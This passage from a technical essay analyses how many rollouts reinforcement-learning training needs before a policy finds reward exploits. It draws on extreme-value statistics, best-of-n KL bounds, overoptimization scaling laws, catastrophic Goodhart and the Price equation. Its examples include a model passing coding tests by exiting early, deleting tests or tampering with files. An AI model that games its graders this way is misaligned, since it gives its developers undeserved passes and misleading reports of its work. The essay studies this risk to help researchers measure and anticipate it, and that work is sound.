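The last column of the table uses a common shortcut, z = √(2 ln n). The share of draws more than z standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−z²/2) divided by z√(2π), and the shortcut ignores the divisor and sets the rest equal to 1/n. But the divisor is about 12.5 at five standard deviations, so ignoring it overstates the depth. The error is more than 50% at n = 16, 10% for R1-Zero and 7% at a billion. Even a 10% error in depth makes a large difference to the count, since reaching the depth that the shortcut gives for R1-Zero would take nearly 80 million draws.

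*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a standard correction that subtracts (ln(ln n) + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)). For R1-Zero this gives 5.09, compared with the exact value of 5.08.

### How the shape of the tail changes the answer

On a bell curve, extra draws soon add very little to the highest value, but they add more when the tail is heavier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of distributions in which the chance of exceeding x falls like e^(−x^θ). The highest of n draws then grows in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). A bell curve corresponds to θ = 2, and smaller values of θ mean heavier tails. A power law, where the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), has a heavier tail than any member of this family,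 and the highest of n draws from it grows as n^(1/a).

| Tail | Cut-off at 1 million draws | Cut-off at 10 million draws | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.75 | 5.20 | 9% |
| Exponential (θ = 1) | 13.8 | 16.1 | 17% |
| θ = ½ | 191 | 260 | 36% |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 216% |

The rows use different units, so only the increases are comparable. Taking ten times as many draws raises the bell-curve maximum by less than half a standard deviation but multiplies the power-law maximum by about three.

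How precise a count needs to be depends on the shape of the tail. On a bell curve, multiplying n by a factor f deepens the cut-off by roughly (ln f)/z standard deviations, so the range for a frontier run, from 10 million to 1 billion rollouts, corresponds to depths of 5.2 to 6.0 standard deviations. Estimating the depth to within 10% requires knowing the count only to within about a factor of 20. If the tail is a power law with exponent 2, the same 10% requires knowing the count to within about 20%, and none of the estimates for undisclosed runs comes close to that. The frontier range would then leave the highest score uncertain by a factor of ten.

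The shape of the tail matters more than a more precise count, but it is hard to observe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. But 16,000 answers reach only about 3.8 standard deviations, so using a normal distribution at 5 or 6 standard deviations extrapolates far past the data.

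Many proxies also have a maximum score. Yano and colleagues apply a classical theorem that the maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three kinds of distribution: one for light tails such as the bell curve's, one for power laws and one for scores with an upper limit. A pass-or-fail test is an extreme case of a limited score, because once one attempt passes, no later attempt can score higher. Standard deviations are therefore a poor measure of how far the search has gone. For a coding run, it makes more sense to leave the depth as a rarity, such as one in 5.3 million, and ask what strange ways of passing are that rare.

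*Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score near the maximum. By that definition, a test that most attempts pass has a heavy tail, even though no score can be far from the rest.

### Which count to use

How extreme the answers to one prompt get depends on how many are drawn for that prompt. In the invented run, the 256 attempts at a bug reach about 2.7 standard deviations, and the 16 from any single version of the policy reach 1.5. R1-Zero's 26 to 60 attempts per question would reach between 1.8 and 2.1 if its scores followed a bell curve. The 5.1 for its 5.3 million completions describes the run's most extreme completion, compared with other answers to the same question, and nobody could predict which question that would be.

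For a general habit that can appear on any prompt, such as making the program exit early with a success status, n is the total number of rollouts in the run. By the formula above, n draws have at least a 95% chance of including a given habit if its frequency is 3/n or higher. A run of 100 million rollouts would very probably include a habit that the starting policy produces once in 33 million attempts, but would have a 5% chance of including one that it produces once in 2 billion.

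Habits that work only on some prompts fall between these two cases. An example is a trick that depends on one programming language or testing tool. For such a habit, n is the number of attempts at the prompts where the habit works.

An error in the count matters more for habits than for bell-curve depths, because it carries over in full. If the true total is 10 million rollouts instead of 100 million, the rarest habit with a 95% chance of appearing is one that occurs in 1 in 3.3 million rollouts instead of 1 in 33 million.

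### Depth as a KL divergence

Researchers often measure optimisation by the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the starting one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the simplest case, in which a procedure keeps drawing until an output falls within a chosen set. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of that set's probability. For the top 1/n of outputs, this is ln n nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or log₂ n bits, so each additional bit halves the fraction of outputs that are acceptable.

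Best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, costs slightly less because the best draw sometimes falls outside the top 1/n:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. Best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the right-hand side.

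| Draws (n) | Bound in nats | Bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 5.3 million | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 28.5 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed 1 bit however many times the model draws, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as is usual for long answers with finely graded scores.

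It is a poor guide for pass-or-fail scores, where many different outputs tie for the top score. If 3 attempts in 16 pass and selection picks at random among the passing ones, the divergence can't exceed log₂(16/3), or 2.4 bits, no matter how large n is.

The bound applies to each prompt separately, and therefore to the average over prompts. The 20.9 bits in the table would apply to someone who drew 5.3 million answers to a single prompt and kept the best. Keeping the best of 16 answers to each of many prompts comes to at most 2.6 bits per prompt, however many prompts there are.

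A quoted divergence should also come with its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists a bound of n − 1 − ln n for the reverse comparison, from the starting policy to the best-of-n policy. At n = 16 that bound is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.8 in the other direction.

### When a higher proxy score stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as the proxy score rises. Because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each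 proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO.

The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the damage builds up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the curve peaked at n = 100, the gain would be gone at about n = 5.2 million. That is an extrapolation, but Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

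Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on the peak, which came at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used their curve to calculate the benefit of retraining the reward model as the policy changes, as Meta did for Llama 2. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance among k reward models adds βd ln k to the final gold score.

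At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n and also did less damage. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the two methods. The methods looked much more alike at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach the same divergence.

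*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula deserves less confidence than the overall shape.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly how the gold score depended on M. In the new experiments, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly as √(ln M). This fitted significantly better than ln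 M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise, but the two fits were hardly distinguishable for the smallest proxy.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve and limits the gain in true quality to

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Since K is about ln n for best-of-n, the first limit is the familiar √(2 ln n). The second limit means that beyond some point, extra draws can't improve true quality because the comparisons don't contain enough information. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the most generous case, that point is at about 1.6 million draws per prompt. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, it is at about 1,600.

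Yano and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of the decline, for problems where answers are either right or wrong and a reward model picks the winner. Suppose right answers have a higher average score but wrong answers have a wider spread. With few draws the averages decide, and the selected answer is usually right. With many draws the spread decides, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. If both groups follow bell curves, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at about

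n* = exp(gap between averages² / (2 × gap between standard deviations²))

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the turning point comes at about 260 draws. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2 instead, it comes at about 270,000. A small change in the reward model can therefore move the turning point by a factor of a thousand, which is a reason to distrust any universal limit on n.

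Yano and colleagues checked real scores from six reward models, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. In some settings, accuracy kept rising or levelled off with more sampling instead of falling.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues studied when the proxy score can rise without any gain in true value. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as a power law's does.

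Suppose an output's quality V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its error X is independent of V and exceeds x with probability 1/x². One output in 16 has a V above 1.5, and the same share has an X above 4. The one-in-a-million cut-offs are 4.8 for V and 1,000 for X. An output with a total score above 1,000 therefore almost certainly has an enormous error and ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V among outputs above a threshold approaches the average across all outputs as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

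The result is much better when errors are independent and tails are light enough. Gao and colleagues show that if the true value V and the error X are both normally distributed, the gain in proxy score divides between them in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, an output 5.1 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is on average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in true value. More selection then always increases true value, though by less than it increases the proxy score.

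A KL penalty does not prevent the heavy-tailed failure. In the power-law example, the average error is 2. If a policy raised the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% and otherwise behaved as before, the average error would rise to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Making errors above a million more frequent instead could produce the same increase with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. In general, a heavy-tailed proxy allows an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. If V is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small divergence.

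A limit on the number of draws gives more protection. Best-of-n can't multiply any output's probability by more than n, so raising those errors from one in a million to 1% takes about 10,000 draws, for which the KL formula gives 8.2 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues also find that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure in their family of distributions. They recommend replacing the KL penalty with a related one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. In experiments where they made the rewards heavy-tailed, the Rényi penalty kept the proxy and gold scores more closely aligned.

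It is uncertain whether real reward models have such errors. Besides sampling answers, Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly, and the best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain 0.02 points with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats, whereas the theorem describes large gains with little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, though, and later reward models could behave differently. Even with a heavy-tailed proxy, the theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that training may well not reach one.

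The favourable result requires the error to be independent of true value, V, as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example where V follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The very highest scores then come only from mediocre outputs, and their average V falls to zero. They suspect that some kind of dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed. Yano and colleagues found a wider spread of scores among wrong answers, which looks like a real case of such dependence.

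Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but that capping a reward that should vary widely creates a new error. For example, a trading program whose reward is capped at some maximum profit gets no extra reward for earning more. Pass-or-fail tests for code are bounded, so their errors can produce an undeserved pass but not an enormous score.

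## How to correct the count for dependence and learning between samples

The raw count of rollouts needs correcting because rollouts are not independent draws from the starting policy. If they were, there would be a strong argument that training never gets near the strange solutions that exploit an imperfect proxy. Learning between rounds can make a rollout count for far more than one independent draw, while similarity between rollouts makes it count for less.

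### The limited-search objection

On a bell curve, the best of a billion rollouts is only about six standard deviations above the mean, and each further standard deviation takes many more rollouts than the last. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. Getting from six to seven takes more than 700 times as many rollouts. If the dangerous solutions are ten standard deviations above the mean, a developer would need about 10^23 rollouts to expect one of them, and no foreseeable growth in computing comes close to allowing that many.

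A long search is also weak evidence of an extreme result. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* argues that search time alone may only reflect the problem or an inefficient method. On this view, a count of 100 million rollouts mostly shows that reinforcement learning is inefficient. Alex Turner's argument that realistic minds don't pick the single best of all possible plans also supports this conclusion.

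The arithmetic is correct for a light-tailed score. It would be nearly sufficient for a developer who generated a billion answers from a fixed model and kept the best one. But training changes the model after every batch, and the changed model generates the next batch.

### Repeated selection

A small example shows how much learning between rounds can matter. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 attempts then scores 1.77 on average. If each new round of 16 is centred on the previous round's best score, with the same spread, the best attempt in the fifth round averages 5 × 1.77, or about 8.8 standard deviations above the original mean.

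The whole procedure uses 80 samples. Eighty independent draws from the original distribution would reach 2.4 standard deviations, and reaching 8.8 would take about 10^18 draws, a billion times the limit in the objection. Depth grows in proportion to the number of rounds in this procedure, but only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of independent draws.

The example can't describe a long run, because gaining 1.77 standard deviations in each of R1-Zero's 650 rounds of generation would have put it more than 1,100 standard deviations above its starting point. Each of the example's assumptions is generous, and weakening them shows which ones matter.

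Diversity usually shrinks during training. If the spread falls to a fraction r of its previous value each round, k rounds reach

1.77 × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

and no number of rounds can exceed 1.77/(1 − r). If the spread halves every time, the ceiling is 3.5 standard deviations.

The next batch may also keep only part of the winner's advantage. An attempt can score well because of a lucky choice that the updated policy rarely repeats, and a single update changes the policy only a little. If a fraction h of the advantage carries over to the next round's average, the best attempt in round k scores 1.77 × (1 + h(k − 1)).

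Noise in the scores weakens selection too, because the apparent winner may have been lucky with a flaky test. If the noise varies as much as the real differences between attempts, the winner's real advantage falls from 1.77 to 1.25. This reduction applies only to noise that changes each time the grader scores an attempt. A grader that passes every program that exits early gives the same undeserved score each time, so later rounds can build on it.

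The table applies these changes to five rounds of 16 attempts. The last column gives the number of independent, noise-free draws needed for the best one to reach the same score on average.

| Change to the example | Best score after five rounds | Equivalent independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 10^18 |
| Noise as large as the real differences | 6.2 | 3 billion |
| Spread falls 20% per round | 5.9 | 400 million |
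| Half the advantage inherited | 5.3 | 10 million |
| Half inherited, and spread falls 10% per round | 4.2 | 40,000 |
| Spread halves each round | 3.4 | 2,000 |
| A tenth of the advantage inherited | 2.5 | 90 |

Repeated selection is better than drawing 80 independent samples in every row except the last. Real training also has many more than five rounds. If half the advantage is inherited and the spread falls 10% per round, 20 rounds use 320 samples and reach 7.9 standard deviations. Reaching that level with independent draws would take hundreds of trillions of them. Progress nearly stops after 20 rounds, because the ceiling under those assumptions is 8.8 standard deviations.

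A KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference policy. Moving a bell curve by d standard deviations without changing its spread gives a divergence of d²/2 nats, so the original five rounds end 39 nats from the start. If the trainer subtracts β times the divergence from the average score, the result is highest at a shift of 1/β standard deviations. With β = 0.25, the average settles 4 standard deviations above where it started.

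A strong penalty can therefore restore the objection's conclusion, but only if the reference stays fixed. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference every 400 steps. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the reference, replacing the reference greatly reduces the total for the same overall change. Each of the five rounds adds 1.6 nats when measured from the round before, for a total of 7.8 nats, compared with 39 under a fixed reference. The shape of the proxy's errors also matters, since Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed errors allow very high scores with little KL divergence.

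### Whether there is a path to the exploit

The chance of finding a particular exploit depends mainly on whether partial versions of it earn reward. Suppose an exploit requires three unusual choices, and the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each. If the choices are independent, all three occur together in one in a billion rollouts, so a run of 100 million rollouts has about a 10% chance of producing the exploit at least once.

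If each choice raises the score by itself, the search is much easier because the policy can learn the choices one at a time. It finds the first after about a thousand attempts, and training can make that choice common before the policy has to find the second. Finding all three then takes a few thousand attempts, plus those needed to reinforce them. A pass-or-fail score doesn't reward the first two choices on that task, so the policy has to find all three together unless another task rewards them separately.

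Easier tasks or outside help can provide the missing steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses problems on which every attempt in a group fails. A little guidance from a teacher on selected problems produced some successes, which reinforcement learning could then build on. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary training did. The same mechanism could in principle lead a model to an exploit through a series of easier ones.

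### What a policy gradient adds to selection

The example keeps one winner and discards everything else. Pure selection of a less drastic kind would raise the probability of each output according to its score, and an output that never appeared could not gain on the other outputs that never appeared. A policy gradient instead changes weights that all outputs share. To a first approximation, one update changes the log-probability of output i by

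η × Σ A_j K_ij

where the sum runs over the sampled outputs j. Here η is the step size, A_j is how much better output j scored than expected, and K_ij measures how strongly learning from output j affects output i. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more detailed equation of this form for reasoning training. It compares the result to replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how successful types grow as a share of a population.

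The K terms account for learning between samples. If an early exit earns a pass on one bug, the update can make early exits more likely on thousands of other bugs. If one successful attempt searches the project's history and another rewrites a configuration file, the updated policy may do both in one attempt, although no earlier attempt did both. Failed attempts also contribute, because the update makes the policy less likely to repeat them.

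*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this in terms of the internal circuits that produce an action. If a model is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens whichever circuits led it to do so, and those circuits can then influence its behavior in new situations. A trick that depends on a general tendency should therefore carry over to later rollouts more reliably than one that depends on an exact sequence of words.

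In coding or mathematics training, the grader provides no slope to follow, so the trainer estimates the gradient from the scores of attempts the policy has already made. This gradient points towards an untried exploit only if the exploit resembles something that scored well. It gives less guidance than the slope of a known formula, which engineers can use to calculate which small change will help before they try it.

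Learning can also narrow the search. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* finds rich-get-richer effects in simulations, where once the policy has found a high-reward action, later learning steers towards it. K_ij can also be negative, as when Cheng and colleagues observed interference between problems with small groups. A single policy-gradient update probably passes on much less of the winner's advantage than a round in the five-round example, but training makes hundreds or thousands of updates and carries what it learns across tasks.

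### How a trait spreads

For a habit that can appear on any prompt, its frequency is more useful than a score in standard deviations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for how the frequency changes in one update. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, T its average over all outputs, and ω the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

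ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability. The last term accounts for traits whose measurement changes with the model, such as a pattern of internal activity. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, such as whether the model deleted the tests, because the same transcript gets the same measurement whichever version of the model wrote it.

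For a yes-or-no trait, the equation means that each update multiplies the odds of the trait by the growth factor of outputs that have it, divided by the growth factor of those that don't. If that ratio is 1.1, a trait that starts in one in a million outputs reaches half of all outputs in about 145 of the invented run's 1,000 updates.

The first part of that climb is much less regular than the formula suggests. At 2,048 rollouts per step, a one-in-a-million habit appears about once every 490 steps, so most updates contain no direct evidence about it. During this period, its odds rise in occasional jumps, or because the trainer reinforced something similar. Once the habit is common enough to appear in every batch, its odds can grow steadily and quickly. The raw count is therefore most useful for estimating the wait for the first few appearances, and much less useful for predicting what happens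 afterwards.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and it was rewarded only for being correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question, or 12,800 rollouts in total. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following suggestions during training was presumably an easier way to earn rewards than doing the arithmetic.

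The equation closely matched this change. To apply it, the experimenters sampled responses from one version of the model and calculated how likely the next version was to write them. A developer could use this method to track a suspected habit during training, but it can't detect a habit that never appears in the samples. In a smaller simulation with 8,192 possible prompt-and-action pairs, a trait that no pair displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

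Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar purpose. It quantifies the training pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward, over habits that score well without such reasoning. More varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because spreading a fixed number of rollouts over more tasks leaves fewer in which a trick specific to one task can earn reward, while a general strategy can earn reward on every task. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is close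 to a straight line on a log-log plot. Two runs with the same number of rollouts can therefore favour very different exploits if one has more varied tasks.

### One bit per rollout

Toby Ord argues, in work published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. This seems to limit how much a model can learn from each sample. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by a reasoning model of o1's generation, so the score provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. He estimates that each token in pre-training provides about 3 bits, even late in the process.

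An attempt provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the success rate is p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A success with a one-in-a-million chance conveys about 20 bits, but it happens so rarely that the average is only 0.00002 bits per attempt. Partial credit can raise the limit. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

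If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million scores was a pass or a fail, together they carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the size of the model. But singling out an outcome with a probability of one in 10^18 takes only about 60 bits. The one-bit limit therefore restricts how many separate things a model can learn from a run much more than how extreme any one of them can be. Ord similarly suggests that reinforcement learning can produce capabilities with great depth in the areas it trains but less breadth, and recalls that DeepMind had a superhuman Go agent that couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

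This argument also shows that the most generous assumption in the five-round example is in its rule for generating the next batch. Naming the best of 16 attempts takes 4 bits, or 20 bits over five rounds, but the result is as rare as one that takes 60 bits to single out. The other 40 bits come from the rule, which centres each new batch on the previous winner with the same spread. That assumes changes to an excellent attempt improve it as often as changes to a mediocre one do. Pre-training may supply some of those 40 bits, since a model trained on millions of programs has learned which variations on a working program are likely to work, but we shouldn't assume it supplies all of them.

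Measured progress in reasoning training is much slower than constant gains per round would imply. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's published training curves for o1 and o3 that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% on a mathematics competition would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model reason for longer achieved a similar gain with about 100 times as much compute per answer. Newer methods may be more efficient, and accuracy on a test can't rise beyond 100%, so the curves don't translate directly into depth. They are still a good reason not to extrapolate from five rounds to a thousand.

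### Near-duplicate attempts

Sixteen attempts that differ only in wording hardly search more widely than one. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from something all the attempts share, such as the same initial plan, and half from choices made separately in each. The best attempt's average lead over the mean then shrinks by a factor of √2, so the best of 16 attempts scores about as high as the best of six independent ones. With a billion attempts related in this way, the best would average 4.3 standard deviations above the mean instead of 6.1, the same as the best of about 70,000 independent draws.

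Training makes such similarity more common. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Among 16 answers to a competition problem, the original model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), while the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model usually began with the same phrase, "Alright, I have this problem".

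Using 3.2 in place of 16 would overcorrect, because similar openings can lead to different solutions. The number of distinct final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0. The relevant kind of similarity depends on what the count is for. Distinct final answers are the better guide for a flaw in how a grader reads those answers, while distinct sequences of actions are better for a trick that involves tampering with files.

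The correction should usually be larger late in a run. If the policy has settled on one approach, another million rollouts mostly repeat it. Training on them may refine that approach considerably, but they provide little evidence of whether an unrelated exploit exists.

### Comparing the trained model with its base model

One way to account for learning and duplication together is to measure the result of training instead of modelling the process. Effective n is the number of independent samples from the starting policy needed to reach the same proxy score as training. For pass-or-fail problems, we can estimate it by finding how many attempts the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) needs to match one attempt by the trained model. An attempt succeeds if its answer is right, and a set of attempts succeeds if at least one of them does.

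Research of this kind has often found that the base model catches up with its trained counterpart when given enough attempts per problem. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and concluded that current training with verifiable rewards mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions that its base model could already reach.

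Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19.8% of the problems with one attempt, and the base model solved 10.3% with one and 20.8% with four. At 256 attempts the two were level, at about 61%. Interpolating between the published figures on a logarithmic scale gives the number of base-model attempts that match each number of trained-model attempts:

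| Trained-model attempts | Problems solved | Matching base-model attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | about 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 29.6% | about 13 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 39.4% | about 41 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 51.9% | about 120 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 61.4% | about 250 | 1.0 |

An effective n of 3.5 is surprisingly low for a model trained for 460 steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but got right after training. The base model solved every one of them within 64 random attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these solutions were not rare in its output. But in the same research, another 2,000 training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper interprets as a modest improvement in reasoning.

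Other experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from small changes. Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the improvement by making the base model begin each answer with "Alright". They recovered 90.5% by letting the base model write the answers but using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning mostly re-ranks tokens the base model already favours. Its alternative method matched the gains on mathematics with orders of magnitude less computation, so a large rollout count doesn't prove that the result required a large search.

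These results are the best empirical support for the limited-search objection, but they are too narrow to establish it. An average over problems can hide large changes on a few of them. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.1% to 50%, the base model would need about 690 attempts to have the same chance of solving it as the trained model has in one. The comparison also uses correct answers to new mathematics problems, and training would reinforce an exploit that works on every training task much more consistently than the solution to any one competition problem.

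Training apparently taught the model useful choices, even though the base model caught up at 256 attempts, but the trained model's repetitive answers partly hid their value. The hybrid that took 4% of its tokens from the trained model solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model itself. Zhang and colleagues caution that the hybrid is a different policy, so its results don't prove that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

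### Estimating effective n from scores and KL divergence

When scores vary continuously, an analyst can estimate effective n by comparing the trained model's average score with the distribution of the base model's scores. If the average has risen by three base-model standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, effective n is about 440 per prompt. This method follows directly from the definition and includes everything the model learned in training, by whatever means. But beyond the number of samples actually drawn from the base model, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail, so a gain of six standard deviations could mean billions of draws or a few hundred.

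KL divergence needs no assumption about the scores. Inverting the best-of-n formula for large n gives

effective n ≈ e^(KL + 1)

with KL in nats. For the original five-round example, 39 nats gives about 2 × 10^17, within a factor of five of the estimate from scores. The agreement is that close because the example moves the policy only in the direction that raises the score.

Reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways that don't affect the score, and these changes add to the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the score less than best-of-n did at the same KL divergence. The 60,000 draws that correspond to 10 nats therefore overestimate effective n for a run that has moved that far. Long answers make the overestimate worse because the divergence adds up over tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model wrote about 6,500 tokens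 per answer on average. A shift of 0.01 nats per token would come to 65 nats, which corresponds to an effective n of about 5 × 10^28. Yet one attempt by the trained model was worth only about 3.5 attempts by the base model.

An average divergence can also be too low to reveal a rare but serious habit. If a habit's frequency rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats.

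For exploits it is therefore better to estimate effective n separately for each habit, from its frequency before and after training. If a habit goes from one in a million outputs to 5%, effective n is about 51,000, because one output from the trained model is as likely to contain the habit as at least one of 51,000 outputs from the starting model. The starting rate is hard to measure, however. A developer who samples the starting model 10,000 times without seeing the habit can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 3 in 10,000. If the trained model then shows the habit 5% of the time, effective n is above about 170, but it could be a thousand or a billion.

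## How to check the estimate against exploits found in training

Exploits that developers have found provide a rough check on a rollout count, because training can't reinforce a behaviour that the policy never produces. If an exploit was extremely rare at the start and the policy still learned it, either the run had a very large number of rollouts or something other than luck led the policy to it. A common exploit provides little evidence about the count, because it would have appeared in almost any run.

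### The chance of a first appearance

The formula for reaching a rare score also gives the chance of finding an exploit. A behaviour with probability p per rollout appears at least once in N rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to DeepSeek-R1's preference-reward steps, R1-Zero's whole run and the point estimate for a frontier run.

| Frequency of the behaviour | 205,000 rollouts | 5.3 million | 100 million |
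|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 18.5% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.2% | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.02% | 0.5% | 10% |

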